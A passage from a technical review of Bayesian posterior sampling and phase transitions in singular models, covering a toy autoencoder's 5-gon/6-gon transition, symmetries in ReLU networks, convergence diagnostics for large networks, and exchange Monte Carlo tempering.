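| Total | about −4.8 |

The factors of $2\pi$ alone cancel the contribution of the prior. With the full total, the formula puts the crossing near $n = 110$.

That figure is not a better prediction than 601, because the Gaussian approximation is poor at 110 observations and understates the 5-gon's share in particular. When the idle arrow grows past its free range, the loss rises only as the cube of the excess, so for a few hundred observations the arrow has more room than the table accounts for. But the table shows that the constant is uncertain by several units, and near $n = 600$ each unit moves the crossing by about 55 observations. The theory predicts well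 that a transition occurs and in which direction, but it predicts the sample size only to within a factor of a few, so agreement to within 100 observations is partly luck.

### Sampling and classification

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with NUTS, using a standard normal prior on all 18 parameters. For each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, each for 5,000 iterations after 500 iterations of burn-in. They kept every tenth draw, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. At each sample size they repeated this with ten random seeds, using a new dataset and new chains each time, and reported the average occupancy with its standard error.

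Two counts determine a sample's phase. The first is $k$, the number of corners of the convex hull of the six arrow tips, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The second is the number of positive biases, which separates the 5-gon from the 5+-gon. Samples that fit none of the main phases are labelled "other".

This rule classifies a sample by the shape of $W$ and the signs of the biases, and a sample can match a phase on both without being near its critical point. If one arrow of a 6-gon shrinks below 0.66, half its normal length, it falls inside the line between its neighbours' tips and the hull has only five corners. Some relatives of the 4-gon have an arrow whose output never fires. That arrow can shrink almost to zero, leaving a hull with three corners although the parameter belongs to the same family. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent errors of this kind could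 invalidate the comparison with theory.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked the classification with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Ordinary distance would not work, because rotating a hexagon or relabelling its corners moves it far across parameter space without changing its shape. To compare two sets of arrows, they rotated each set so that a chosen arrow pointed along the horizontal axis, listed the arrows in anticlockwise order, and took the smallest distance over all choices of the two aligned arrows. They then added the number of positions at which the signs of the biases differed.

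They then inspected several samples from each cluster. At $n = 1{,}000$, the largest cluster consisted of 6-gons with biases near the optimal value. A smaller cluster contained 5-gons, some with a short sixth arrow, and there were a few 5+-gons. Because the classification does not define the clusters, agreement between the two is good evidence that the labels describe the samples correctly. The check is less sensitive to the biases because the distance uses only their signs. It also does not test whether the chains visited each cluster in the right proportion.

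### The observed transition

The sampled occupancies of the 5-gon and 6-gon cross between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$. Inspecting the clusters at $n = 500$, 700 and 1,000 confirms that the dominant phase changes, and both 5-gons and 6-gons appear on each side of the crossing.

Below $n = 400$ the comparison is much less informative, because the posterior is too spread out to classify reliably. High-loss variants of the 4-gon also begin to take up a noticeable share of the posterior, and there may be other phases that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the curves in this range, even where theory and experiment appear to agree.

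In a smaller version of the network with four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it holds most of the posterior at every sample size tested, as the theory predicts. With five inputs, the samples show a transition from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. A variant of the 4-gon with one positive bias has lower loss than the standard one but never dominates the posterior, as predicted. The position of the five-input transition is a weak test of the theory because Chen and colleagues list four possible learning coefficients for the 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5. With their prior constants, these put the transition at a sample size anywhere from about 190 to 380.

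Differences between datasets complicate the measured curves. For a 5-gon that drops a particular input, one observation's contribution to the log-odds has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Nearly all of this variation comes from the dropped input, because the 5-gon fits an observation much worse when that input is large. Over 600 observations, the standard deviation of the total reaches 4.2, enough to turn even odds into 67 to 1 in either direction.

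The 5-gon partly benefits from this variation because it can omit any one of the six inputs. On any given dataset, most of its posterior mass omits the input whose absence increases the loss least. At $n = 600$ this raises the log-odds of the 5-gon by about 4 on average, compared with a calculation from the expected loss. The effect delays the transition and makes the average over ten datasets change more gradually than the occupancy in any one of them. The measured curve is therefore not directly comparable with the predicted width of 240 observations.

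### How the sampler fails at 4,000 samples

With much larger datasets the chains freeze, as they did in the one-parameter example. Chen and colleagues show a run at $n = 4{,}000$ in which most of the six chains begin in the 5+-gon phase and rarely leave it, and only one of those reaches the 6-gon. Another chain stays within a very narrow band of loss for many iterations. The share of 6-gons among the samples depends mainly on how many chains were already in the 6-gon phase after burn-in.

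A naive reading of that run would give the 5+-gon a large occupancy. The free energy formula rules this out. The 5+-gon and the 6-gon have the same learning coefficient, so the logarithmic terms cancel and the difference between their local free energies is

$$0.01361 \times 4{,}000 - 2.75 = 51.7.$$

The odds against the 5+-gon are therefore about $e^{52}$, or more than $10^{22}$ to one. The terms missing from the constant amount to a few units at most, and the standard deviation between datasets is about 9 at this sample size, both far smaller than 52. The apparent occupancy of the 5+-gon is an artefact of the starting points.

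The chains tend to occupy the 5+-gon because they can reach it from the 5-gon without raising the loss. In a 5-gon with no sixth arrow, raising the sixth bias $b$ above zero changes the loss by $b^2 - b/6$, which is negative until $b$ reaches 1/6 and lowest at 1/12. To get from the 5+-gon to the 6-gon, a chain must grow a new arrow, which at first raises the loss.

Ordinary training follows a similar path. Chen and colleagues trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 observations, starting near a 4-gon, and saw runs pass to a 5-gon and then to a 5+-gon, with a plateau in the loss at each stage. They never saw a run pass from a 5-gon to a 6-gon, although the sampled posterior already favours the 6-gon at that sample size. A training run can therefore remain in a phase that holds little of the posterior.

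This makes it less likely that the transition near 650 is caused by freezing. If random starts tend to end in the 5+-gon, chains that freeze as $n$ grows should increase the share of 5+-gons. In the samples, however, the 6-gon takes over while the 5+-gon stays rare. The argument would be stronger with chains started in the 5-gon and in the 6-gon at each sample size, the comparison that revealed the false transition in the one-parameter example.

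### The two trace plots

Chen and colleagues used two plots to check whether their chains were sampling properly. The first shows the theoretical loss of each sample in the order the chain drew them. A chain stuck in one place appears as a narrow horizontal band. The second is the same plot with each sample coloured by phase. A chain fails this check if all its samples are in one phase while other chains on the same dataset visit more.

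Both plots show a problem in the run at 4,000 but not in the runs behind the occupancy curves. At $n = 1{,}000$, where the 6-gon dominates, every chain in the example that Chen and colleagues display also visited minor phases, so those chains were not completely frozen.

A chain that is frozen in one phase but moves freely inside it can go unnoticed on the loss plot, because its band has the normal width. Some phases are also hard to tell apart on the plot. Within a phase, the loss of a sample exceeds the loss at the critical point by about $\lambda/n$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\lambda}/n$. At $n = 600$, 5-gon samples therefore have losses near 0.080 and 5+-gon samples near 0.076, each with a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the two bands overlap.

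The coloured plot separates the phases but does not test their proportions. A chain passes if it visits each phase once, and one visit is little evidence of how much time the chain should spend there. Suppose the six chains made 30 round trips in total between two equally probable phases. The plots would show no problem, yet the standard error of the occupancy would be about 6 percentage points for that dataset. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of crossings. Repeating the experiment on ten datasets reduces the effect of these random errors, and the standard errors across datasets include them.

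Neither plot can show a phase that every chain missed. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using the closed-form loss to search for critical points without sampling, but their catalogue may still be incomplete.

### The missing factor of one half

The prediction of 601 depends on an inconsistency in the paper. Chen and colleagues define the model by

$$p(x|w) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - f(x,w)\|^2\right),$$

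so the negative log-likelihood of an observation is half its squared error. They then say that they drop terms that do not depend on $w$, and write the loss as the expected squared error without the half. But the half multiplies a quantity that does depend on $w$. The losses in the table above, and with them the prediction of 601, belong to the version without it.

Keeping the factor of one half in the exponent changes $\Delta L$ to $-0.010275$. With the same $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta c$, the crossing moves from 601 to about 1,317, well beyond the observed range. At $n = 4{,}000$ the 5+-gon would still be about 24 units behind the 6-gon, so the choice of exponent does not resolve the problem with the frozen run.

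The evidence conflicts on which posterior the sampler used. The agreement between 601 and the observed crossing seems to favour the version without the half. But according to the description of the experiments, the likelihood passed to the sampler was the product of $p(x|w)$ over the observations, with $p(x|w)$ as defined above, which includes the half.

The constant terms also support including the factor of 1/2 in the loss. A crossing at 650 requires $\Delta c$ to be about 3.6 without the factor and about −3.0 with it. The estimate from the table is −4.8 without the factor. Including the factor also halves the curvatures, which lowers the estimate to −5.8. The estimate therefore falls short by 8.4 without the factor and by 2.8 with it. The 5-gon is free to drop the input whose removal raises the loss least, which closes about half of the gap in both cases and leaves the version with the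 factor much closer to the observed crossing. This is only moderate evidence, because the Gaussian estimate is rough at these sample sizes.

The run at $n = 1{,}000$ gives another hint. If the crossing is at 650, the 5-gon's share at 1,000 should be about 0.14% without the half (4 of 3,000 samples) and 5% with it (150 samples). Chen and colleagues found a distinct cluster of 5-gons there, which fits 150 better than 4. However, a single dataset that happened to favour the 5-gon could produce the same cluster.

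*Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective* (Cook, 2025) is a statistician's post that followed a talk by Susan Wei, one of Chen's co-authors. Its R code for generating the data adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the target outputs. A likelihood with that noise level would multiply the squared error by 200, and by the free energy formula the 6-gon would then have the lower free energy at every sample size. The samples instead show a transition at several hundred observations, so the sampler cannot have used that noise level in its likelihood. This does not settle whether the factor on the squared error was 1/2 or 1.

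The web page for the paper by Chen and colleagues lists code, but neither the page nor the paper specifies the exponent in the program that produced the occupancy curves, so it remains unclear whether the sampler included the factor of one half. A rerun could settle this even if $\Delta c$ is unknown. At $n = 1{,}000$, the average loss of samples in the 6-gon phase should be about 0.057 if the sampler omitted the factor and about 0.065 if it included it, because halving the exponent doubles the typical excess over the minimum loss.

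With either exponent, the posterior transitions from favouring the 5-gon at smaller $n$ to favouring the 6-gon at larger $n$. But the choice of exponent matters for the claim that the free energy formula, with a constant taken from the prior alone, predicted the critical sample size to within about 10%.

### Later work on the same autoencoder

An independent repeat of the occupancy measurement would help with both the factor of one half and the reliability of the chains. Neubauer and Assis say they reproduced Chen and colleagues' results before extending them to less sparse inputs, but their detailed results come from 4,000 training runs and local estimates of the learning coefficient. They do not report posterior samples or an occupancy curve.

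They do raise a possible objection to the list of phases. The best solution they found for their inputs was a hexagon with arrows of length $\sqrt{2}$ and biases of −1, which is not on the list. Chen told them that he and his colleagues had not classified it because it lies on a boundary where the loss is not analytic, meaning that no single power series describes the loss there. If this hexagon also had the lowest loss in the original problem, the theory would have been used to compare the wrong phases.

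The two studies get different results for this hexagon because they use different inputs. In the sparsest case of Neubauer and Assis's training runs, every nonzero input equals 1, and the hexagon reconstructs the inputs perfectly. Chen and colleagues allow every value between 0 and 1. On those inputs the same hexagon has a loss of 0.083, higher than that of either the 5-gon or the 6-gon.

Lakkapragada (2025) uses the autoencoder to test an Arrhenius-style hypothesis, named after the chemical law in which a reaction's rate falls exponentially with the height of an energy barrier. The hypothesis concerns how quickly a system changes phase, and testing it would not measure each polygon's share of the posterior.

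## ReLU networks and an image classifier: symmetric copies and what a chain must visit

Each phase of the toy autoencoder came in many identical copies, because the six inputs can be arranged around a polygon in any order. In larger networks, the copies outnumber the samples that any chain could draw. A chain can still measure occupancy without visiting most of the copies, but only if it visits the phases in the right proportions.

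### Copies from reordering and rescaling

Take a network with one layer of $d$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $i$, and $q_i$ is its outgoing weight. Swapping two units changes the order of the terms but not their sum, so a solution with $d$ different units has $d!$ copies. With 50 hidden units that is about $3\times10^{64}$. Statisticians call such a model un-identified, a term that *Symmetries of Neural Networks* applies to this case.

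Mixture models have the same symmetry. The two clusters in the example by Yao and colleagues had known, unequal weights, so swapping their centres gave a worse fit. With equal weights, the swap would only rename the clusters. Statisticians call it label switching when a chain makes this swap during a run. Equal weights would also make each centre average 0 over the full posterior, although the clusters lie near 5 and −5. The distance between the centres does not depend on the labels, so its average would still be correct.

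ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. For any $\alpha > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying $w_i$ and $b_i$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $q_i$ by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. These copies form a continuous curve but are not equally probable, because the prior density changes along it. Under a standard normal prior, the density is highest where the incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. If both lengths are 1, doubling the incoming length and halving the outgoing one lowers the density by a factor of about 3.

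Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, list this balance between layers as one of three effects of redundant units. Another is that weight can move between units along sets of equal probability. This can happen under a normal prior because the negative log prior density for a balanced unit is the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors, plus a constant. Splitting one unit into two parallel units with the same total product therefore leaves the prior density unchanged.

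### Which copies a chain must reach

If the prior treats all hidden units alike, reordered copies of a region have exactly the same posterior mass. Let $R$ be the part of parameter space that a chain explores properly. Its estimate of the occupancy of phase A is

$$\frac{P(A\cap R)}{P(R)},$$

which is correct whenever $R$ contains the same fraction of every phase. A chain that sees one part in $10^{64}$ of each phase meets this condition.

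The condition can fail when phases have different numbers of copies. In a network with three hidden units, a phase with three distinct units has six copies, and a phase in which two of the units are identical has three. Suppose each phase holds half of the posterior and a chain explores one copy of each. The chain will spend a third of its time in the phase with six copies, because each of those copies holds half as much probability as a copy of the other phase.

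Many analysts sort each sample's hidden units, for example by bias, so that they can compare samples from different copies. Sorting removes the arbitrary labels, but it does not change how often the chain visited each phase, so it cannot correct errors in the estimated phase proportions.

### Two hidden units that can merge into one

In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll describes his 2021 master's thesis, which demonstrated phase transitions in the posteriors of small ReLU networks. He varied the function that generated the data instead of the number of observations.

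The first network has two inputs, drawn uniformly from the square $[-1,1]^2$, and two hidden units. Its nine parameters have standard normal priors. The true function also has two units, each with a bias of −1/3 and an outgoing weight of 1. Their incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point at an angle $\theta$ above the horizontal, one to the right and one to the left. When $\theta$ reaches 90 degrees, the vectors coincide, and a single unit with twice the outgoing weight can compute the whole function.

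To remove the scaling symmetry, Carroll replaced each incoming weight with an effective weight, $\hat{w}_i = |q_i|\,w_i$, which is the same for all rescaled copies. He then used annuli to define the phases. A sample belongs to the two-unit phase if both effective weights have lengths within a small tolerance of 1. It belongs to the one-unit phase if one length is close to 0 and the other is close to 2.

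At each angle he ran four trials of the NUTS sampler, with 20,000 samples per trial, and averaged the share of samples in each phase. The two-unit phase had the larger share up to $\theta = 1.26$ radians, or 72 degrees, and the one-unit phase had it from there to 90 degrees. At 72 degrees the true arrows are still 36 degrees apart, so the one-unit phase cannot reproduce the true function exactly when its share becomes the larger one.

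This is the same trade-off as in a transition driven by sample size, except that $n$ stays fixed while the difference in loss shrinks. The usual theory of the learning coefficient does not strictly apply because the ReLU has a sharp corner. Watanabe proved an upper bound on the free energy in which half the parameter count of the smallest equivalent network replaces $\lambda$. This value is 4.5 for two units and 2.5 for one.

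The bound counts every parameter, but each active unit has one scaling direction along which the loss does not change. Deducting these directions gives 3.5 and 2 if the spare unit never fires, so the difference in $\lambda$ is 1.5 instead of 2. With 1,000 observations, and ignoring constant terms, the posterior would favor the one-unit phase if its excess loss were below about 0.010, compared with 0.014 for a difference of 2.

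Carroll found that more samples fell outside both phases at intermediate angles, and attributed this to the fixed annuli, which do not fit the phases equally well at all angles. One probable reason is that the two true arrows sum to one of length $2\sin\theta$, so the best single unit has an effective weight of roughly 1.9 at the crossing and 1.7 at 57 degrees, while the annulus stays centred on 2.

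The rule can also miss units that do nothing. A unit with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ outputs zero everywhere on the input square if its bias is below $-(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, whatever the length of its effective weight. Under the standard normal prior, a unit has an 11% chance of this. If such a unit's effective weight is not close to zero, the rule counts the sample as neither phase, although the network uses only one unit.

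### The influence of the prior

At 90 degrees, both phases contain parameters that compute the true function. These parameters lie on a line where the two effective weights point the same way and their lengths add up to 2. The two-unit phase held very little of the posterior, even though the annuli cover equal lengths of this line. If the samples had been spread evenly along it, the two phases would have had equal shares.

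A normal prior centred on zero might have caused this by favouring small weights. Carroll tried priors with larger standard deviations, and the one-unit phase was still preferred, but the chains became unstable and produced samples with very high loss, a sign that they had not converged. He did not pursue these runs, so they do not settle the prior's influence.

A calculation can settle part of the question without sampling. Combine a unit's effective weight and effective bias into one vector of length $s$. Under a standard normal prior on the original parameters, the density of this vector is proportional to

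$$\int_0^\infty q^{-3}\,e^{-(q^2+s^2/q^2)/2}\,dq,$$

which grows as $1/s^2$ when $s$ is small. A short effective vector has a high density because many parameters produce it: a tiny outgoing weight makes almost any incoming weights harmless.

At 90 degrees the two vectors must sum to a vector of length 2.11. The prior density is about 25 times higher when one of the two has length 0.1 than when each has length 1.05. For an extremely wide prior the factor is about 31. Widening the prior therefore does not remove its bias towards the one-unit phase, which comes from multiplying incoming and outgoing weights. The data reduce this bias by a factor of about 3, because small changes in a short vector move the unit's boundary a long way and worsen the fit. Carroll's result under wider priors is thus plausible, even though the chains that produced it were unreliable.

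### Two phases that compute the same function

A second experiment used three hidden units whose incoming weight vectors point 120 degrees apart, again with biases of −1/3. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) + z$, reversing the signs of all the incoming weights and biases subtracts the sum of the three values of $z$ from the network's output. When the weight vectors have equal length, they cancel and leave only the biases, so the sum is −1 for every input. The reversed network therefore computes the same function if its constant $c$ is −1 instead of 0.

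No reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other, so these are two phases. To classify samples, Carroll placed small balls around the effective weights expected in each version and accepted the units in any order. He then lengthened one of the true arrows from 1 to 3. The original version held more of the posterior at every length, even 1, where both versions fit perfectly. The reversed version lost its remaining share at a length of about 2, because the arrows no longer cancelled and a constant could not offset the difference.

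Carroll suggested that the two versions may have the same learning coefficient but different lower-order geometry. The prior accounts for some of the preference, because moving $c$ from 0 to −1 lowers the prior density by a factor of $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65. The shape of the loss probably accounts for more. Each reversed unit is active on about two thirds of the input square, compared with about a third for each original unit, so the same error in a weight affects about twice as many inputs.

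Sampling is harder here than in the two-unit network, where a chain can pass between phases at 90 degrees by gradually shrinking one unit. To reverse three units, a chain has to pass through networks that fit badly. If each trial were a single chain that never crossed between the two versions, the average over four trials could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and would depend on where the chains started. Starting runs in both versions would test for this.

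### Three chains on an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment. They did not list the phases, and they judged the chains mainly by their predictions. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image classifier and on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using 512 of Google's TPU chips and computing every gradient on the full dataset. They aimed to describe the posterior as accurately as possible, not to propose a practical method.

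Sampling takes so much computation because each simulated path is long. If a weight's posterior is the same as its normal prior, with standard deviation $\alpha$, the weight oscillates in the simulation with period $2\pi\alpha$. Izmailov and colleagues stopped each path after a quarter of a period, when the position of such a weight depends only on its random initial momentum. For the image classifier, this took 70,248 steps per sample, and every step required a gradient over 40,960 images from CIFAR-10.

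They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. For the film reviews they kept 400 samples from each of three chains.

| Quantity compared between chains | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities, images | $\hat{R}$ below 1.1 for about 91% |
| Predicted probabilities, film reviews | $\hat{R}$ below 1.1 for about 98% |
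| Individual weights | $\hat{R}$ small for most, very large for some |

Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains mix well in function space (their predictions) and less well in weight space. They acknowledged that the large R-hat values for some weights show the chains sampling different distributions there. With the same amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one, which they took as a sign that barriers in the posterior do little to obstruct the sampler.

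A user in the Stan sampling software forum thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* was surprised by such low $\hat{R}$ values in a model that should have many modes. Izmailov and colleagues' explanation is that a single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, but that one connected region can contain a wide variety of functions. They plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from one chain and saw three apparently separate peaks. The chain had travelled between them, so a route must exist outside the plane. Peaks in a cross-section are therefore weak evidence for separate phases.

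### The objection that the chains did not cover the posterior

Lucius Bushnaq, who writes on singular learning theory, has argued that these chains did not sample the posterior properly. He points out that the posterior is a distribution over weights and that many weight settings can compute the same function, so a chain can mix well in predictions without mixing well in weights. He suspects that the chains jumped quickly from basin to basin and spent too little time in the large basins that correspond to simple solutions.

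His suspicion began with the reported performance, because he expects a correct Bayesian average to generalise at least as well as ordinary training and understood the paper to have found the opposite. Izmailov and colleagues did find this on artificially corrupted images, but on ordinary test data their samples were more accurate than both standard training and ensembles of separately trained networks. Bayesian updating carries no guarantee for test data from a different distribution than the training data, so poor results on corrupted images are weak evidence of a faulty sampler.

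Bushnaq's proposed mechanism is also unlikely. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with an acceptance test leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved quickly between basins would, over a long run, spend time in each in proportion to its mass. The chains would spend too little time in large basins only if they moved between basins too rarely. The large values of $\hat{R}$ for some weights suggest that each chain stayed in its own region.

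Even so, he is right on his main point, that agreement in predictions does not establish the proportions of the posterior. The paper implies that it did not need to establish them because its focus was mostly on predictions. That is reasonable when studying predictive performance, but not when measuring occupancy.

### Weights are too strict a test and predictions too lenient

The disagreement in weights could be harmless, though Bushnaq treats it as confirmation that the chains failed. Suppose three chains each explore a different reordered copy of the same phases, in the correct proportions. A particular weight might have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain and 0.45 between copies, the width of the prior in the image classifier. Its $\hat{R}$ would then be about 4.6, even though every estimate of occupancy was right.

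A small $\hat{R}$ for a weight is also an unreliable sign of success. In a large network, the data barely constrain many individual weights, so their posteriors resemble the prior. Kobialka and colleagues list this conformity to the prior as an effect of redundancy. For such a weight, the quarter-period path produces an almost independent value at every iteration, so the chains agree from the start even if each stays in a single phase.

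Comparing predictions avoids the problem of reordered copies, but it can hide differences between phases. The original and reversed networks in Carroll's experiment make identical predictions. If one chain stayed in the original version and another in the reversed version, $\hat{R}$ for every prediction would be close to 1, even though the estimated occupancy of the original version would be 100% from one chain and zero from the other.

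The phases do not have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose that two of three chains are frozen in phase A and the third in phase B, and that the average predictions of A and B for some image differ by $\delta$. If the predictions vary within each chain with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\hat{R} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{\delta^2}{3\sigma^2}}.$$

This stays below 1.1 as long as $\delta$ is less than about $0.8\sigma$. Phases with moderately different predictions can therefore pass the test for most images, even if no chain crosses between them. The statistic exceeded 1.1 for 9% of the image probabilities, however, which indicates that the three chains had not fully converged to the same predictions.

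All three chains can also miss the same phase, as in the one-parameter example, and their predictions may then agree perfectly. This agreement is good evidence that the chains would make similar forecasts, at least for the inputs tested, but it provides almost no evidence about a phase that none of them visited.

### Removing symmetry and running more chains

Networks can be built with fewer symmetric copies, for instance by fixing some weights so that the hidden units are no longer interchangeable. Such networks can be faster and more effective to train as Bayesian models, and their weights are easier to compare between chains because fewer reorderings are possible. The benefit for estimating occupancy is smaller than the number of removed copies suggests, because a chain did not need to visit those copies. The barriers that matter are those between phases that are not copies of each other,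 and removing a symmetry may not lower them.

Another approach is to start many short chains from separately trained networks. This gives good predictions with far less computation than the run by Izmailov and colleagues, and more starting points make it less likely that every chain misses a phase. But if the short chains stay where they start, the share of chains in each phase measures how often training ends there. In the toy autoencoder, where training stalled in the 5+-gon, a hundred such chains would give consistent results and put most of the posterior probability on the wrong polygon.

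To compare which phases chains occupy, a researcher needs quantities that stay the same when hidden units are reordered or rescaled but differ between phases. In a small ReLU network, the sorted lengths of the effective weights and the number of idle units both qualify, and would separate Carroll's one-unit phase from his two-unit phase. His original and reversed versions have the same sorted lengths, so separating them also requires the directions of the weights or the constant $c$. These quantities distinguish only phases the researcher already has in mind, and nobody has a list of the phases of a 20-layer image classifier.

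## Spectra with an unknown number of peaks: tempering and thermodynamic integration

A spectrum records how strongly a material absorbs or emits radiation at each energy. Physicists often model it as a sum of peaks, because each peak corresponds to a transition between energy levels. Bayesian spectral deconvolution infers the height, position and width of every peak, and usually the number of peaks. Each solution is a list of peaks, so the phases are easier to describe than those of an image classifier, but an ordinary Markov chain rarely moves between them.

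With $K$ Gaussian peaks the model is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_k)^2}{2s_k^2}\right).$$

The posterior over peak parameters is singular because a peak of height zero can have any position and width, and two peaks in the same place can divide their height in any proportion. It also has many separate modes. If one broad peak covers two narrow features while another peak fits noise, a sampler has to pass through worse fits to reach a better one. Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2017), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks*, point out that the formula for a sum of peaks also describes a radial basis function network, a type of neural network.

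### Exchange Monte Carlo

The usual sampler for this problem comes from physics. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, proposed it for spin glasses, disordered magnets whose simulations get stuck in the same way. It runs several chains, called replicas, at a ladder of inverse temperatures $0 = \beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots < \beta_M = 1$. Write $E = nL_n(w)$ for the energy of a replica. Each cycle has three steps:

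1. Update every replica with a few ordinary moves, such as Metropolis steps, that preserve the tempered posterior at its own rung.
2. Choose neighbouring rungs $j$ and $k$ and propose that their replicas exchange parameters.
3. Accept the exchange with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ e^{(\beta_k-\beta_j)(E_k-E_j)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the replica at $\beta = 1$ has energy 50 and its neighbour at $\beta = 0.85$ has energy 52. The exchange succeeds with probability $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%. If the hotter replica had energy 48, the exchange would be certain.

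This rule leaves the joint distribution of all the replicas unchanged, so the samples at $\beta = 1$ still follow the ordinary posterior. Jonoska Stojkova and Campbell (2019) show in *Parallel Tempering via Simulated Tempering Without Normalizing Constants* that the normalising constants cancel, so the rule doesn't require the free energy of any rung. A set of parameters stuck in one phase can move to a hot rung, cross to another phase there, and return to $\beta = 1$.

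The time for such a round trip depends on how the sampler chooses pairs. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (Nabika, Nagata and colleagues, 2025) compares two schemes that divide the neighbouring pairs into two alternating sets. The round-trip time grows with the square of the number of rungs if the sampler picks one of the sets at random each time, but only in proportion to the number of rungs if it strictly alternates between them. Strict alternation is the basis of non-reversible parallel tempering.

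### Swap rates and the learning coefficient

Exchanges rarely succeed if the energy distributions at neighbouring temperatures hardly overlap. *Asymptotic behavior of exchange ratio in exchange Monte Carlo method* (Nagata and Watanabe, 2008) analyses the average exchange rate in the low-temperature limit. This rate's dependence on the learning coefficient follows from the volume formula for a single phase.

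The volume of parameters whose energy is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$ (taking $m = 1$). At inverse temperature $\beta$, the excess energy therefore has a density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\beta\epsilon}$, which is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/\beta$. Nabika and colleagues show that the average swap rate equals twice the probability that the colder replica has the higher energy. For two gamma distributions, this depends only on $\lambda$ and the ratio $r$ of the two inverse temperatures:

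$$J = 2\,I_{1/(1+r)}(\lambda,\lambda) \approx 1 - (r-1)\frac{\Gamma(\lambda+\frac12)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma(\lambda)}.$$

Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, and the approximation holds when $r$ is close to 1.

| Learning coefficient | $r = 1.18$ | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| 7 | 76% | 46% | 21% |
| 18 | 62% | 23% | 4% |

A geometric ladder, in which each rung is a fixed multiple of the one before, therefore has the same swap rate throughout its cold part. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, describe this ladder as a common choice. Keeping the swap rate fixed requires the number of rungs to grow roughly as $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\log n$.

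A singular model has a lower $\lambda$ than a regular one with the same number of parameters, so its replicas exchange more often on the same temperature ladder. This fits what Nagata and Watanabe (2008) proposed in *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines*, that the method helps more with singular models than with regular ones. They supported this proposal by comparing free energies computed with the sampler to theoretical values.

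The formula assumes a single phase. When two phases of different loss coexist, the energies form two clusters and fewer swaps succeed. *Domain-Wall Free-Energy of Spin Glass Models* recommends using short preliminary runs to place the rungs so that all swap rates are equal. According to its appendix, the exact placement matters little for systems such as spin glasses, whose specific heat (the variance of $\beta E$) does not diverge at the transition.

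*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* proposes using the theoretical swap rate to check convergence. For the toy autoencoder, this check could in principle distinguish the phases. With $r = 1.18$, the expected rate is 76% in the 5-gon ($\lambda = 7$) and 74% in the 6-gon ($\lambda = 8.5$), a difference detectable with a few thousand proposed swaps. But if every replica is stuck in the 5-gon, the measured rate will match the theory for the 5-gon, so the check reveals the error only if we already know which phase should dominate.

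### Tempering and sample size

The tempered posterior $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)$ depends on $n$ and $\beta$ only through their product, apart from the dependence of $L_n$ on the data. If the average loss stays fixed, 1,000 observations at $\beta = 0.6$ give the same distribution as 600 at $\beta = 1$. A temperature ladder at large $n$ therefore passes through the posteriors for all smaller sample sizes, and its replicas must cross any transition between them. In the toy autoencoder at $n = 4{,}000$, where the chains of Chen and colleagues froze, the transition near $n = 650$ would appear at $\beta \approx 0.16$.

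In the two-well example at its critical sample size of 122, a local sampler stays frozen in one well. A ladder with rungs at $n\beta = 122$, 61, 30.5 and so on, halving each time, lets the hot replicas cross. At $n\beta = 10$, both wells have substantial occupancy and a crossing takes about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, steps. At the $n\beta = 3.8$ rung, it takes about 45 steps. The theoretical swap rate for a ratio of 2 is 87% within well A and 78% within well B, so parameters move quickly between the cold end, where we want to measure the occupancy, and the hot end, where crossing is easy.

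Because every rung produces samples, one run on one dataset also gives a curve of occupancy against $n\beta$. This curve only approximates the one that fresh datasets of each size would give, because the log-odds vary less between datasets under tempering. If one observation contributes a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to the log-odds, $n$ tempered observations give a standard deviation of $\beta\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while $n\beta$ fresh observations give $\sigma\sqrt{n\beta}$. For the toy autoencoder at an effective sample size of 600, the standard deviation is 4.2 with 600 fresh observations and 1.6 with 4,000 tempered ones.

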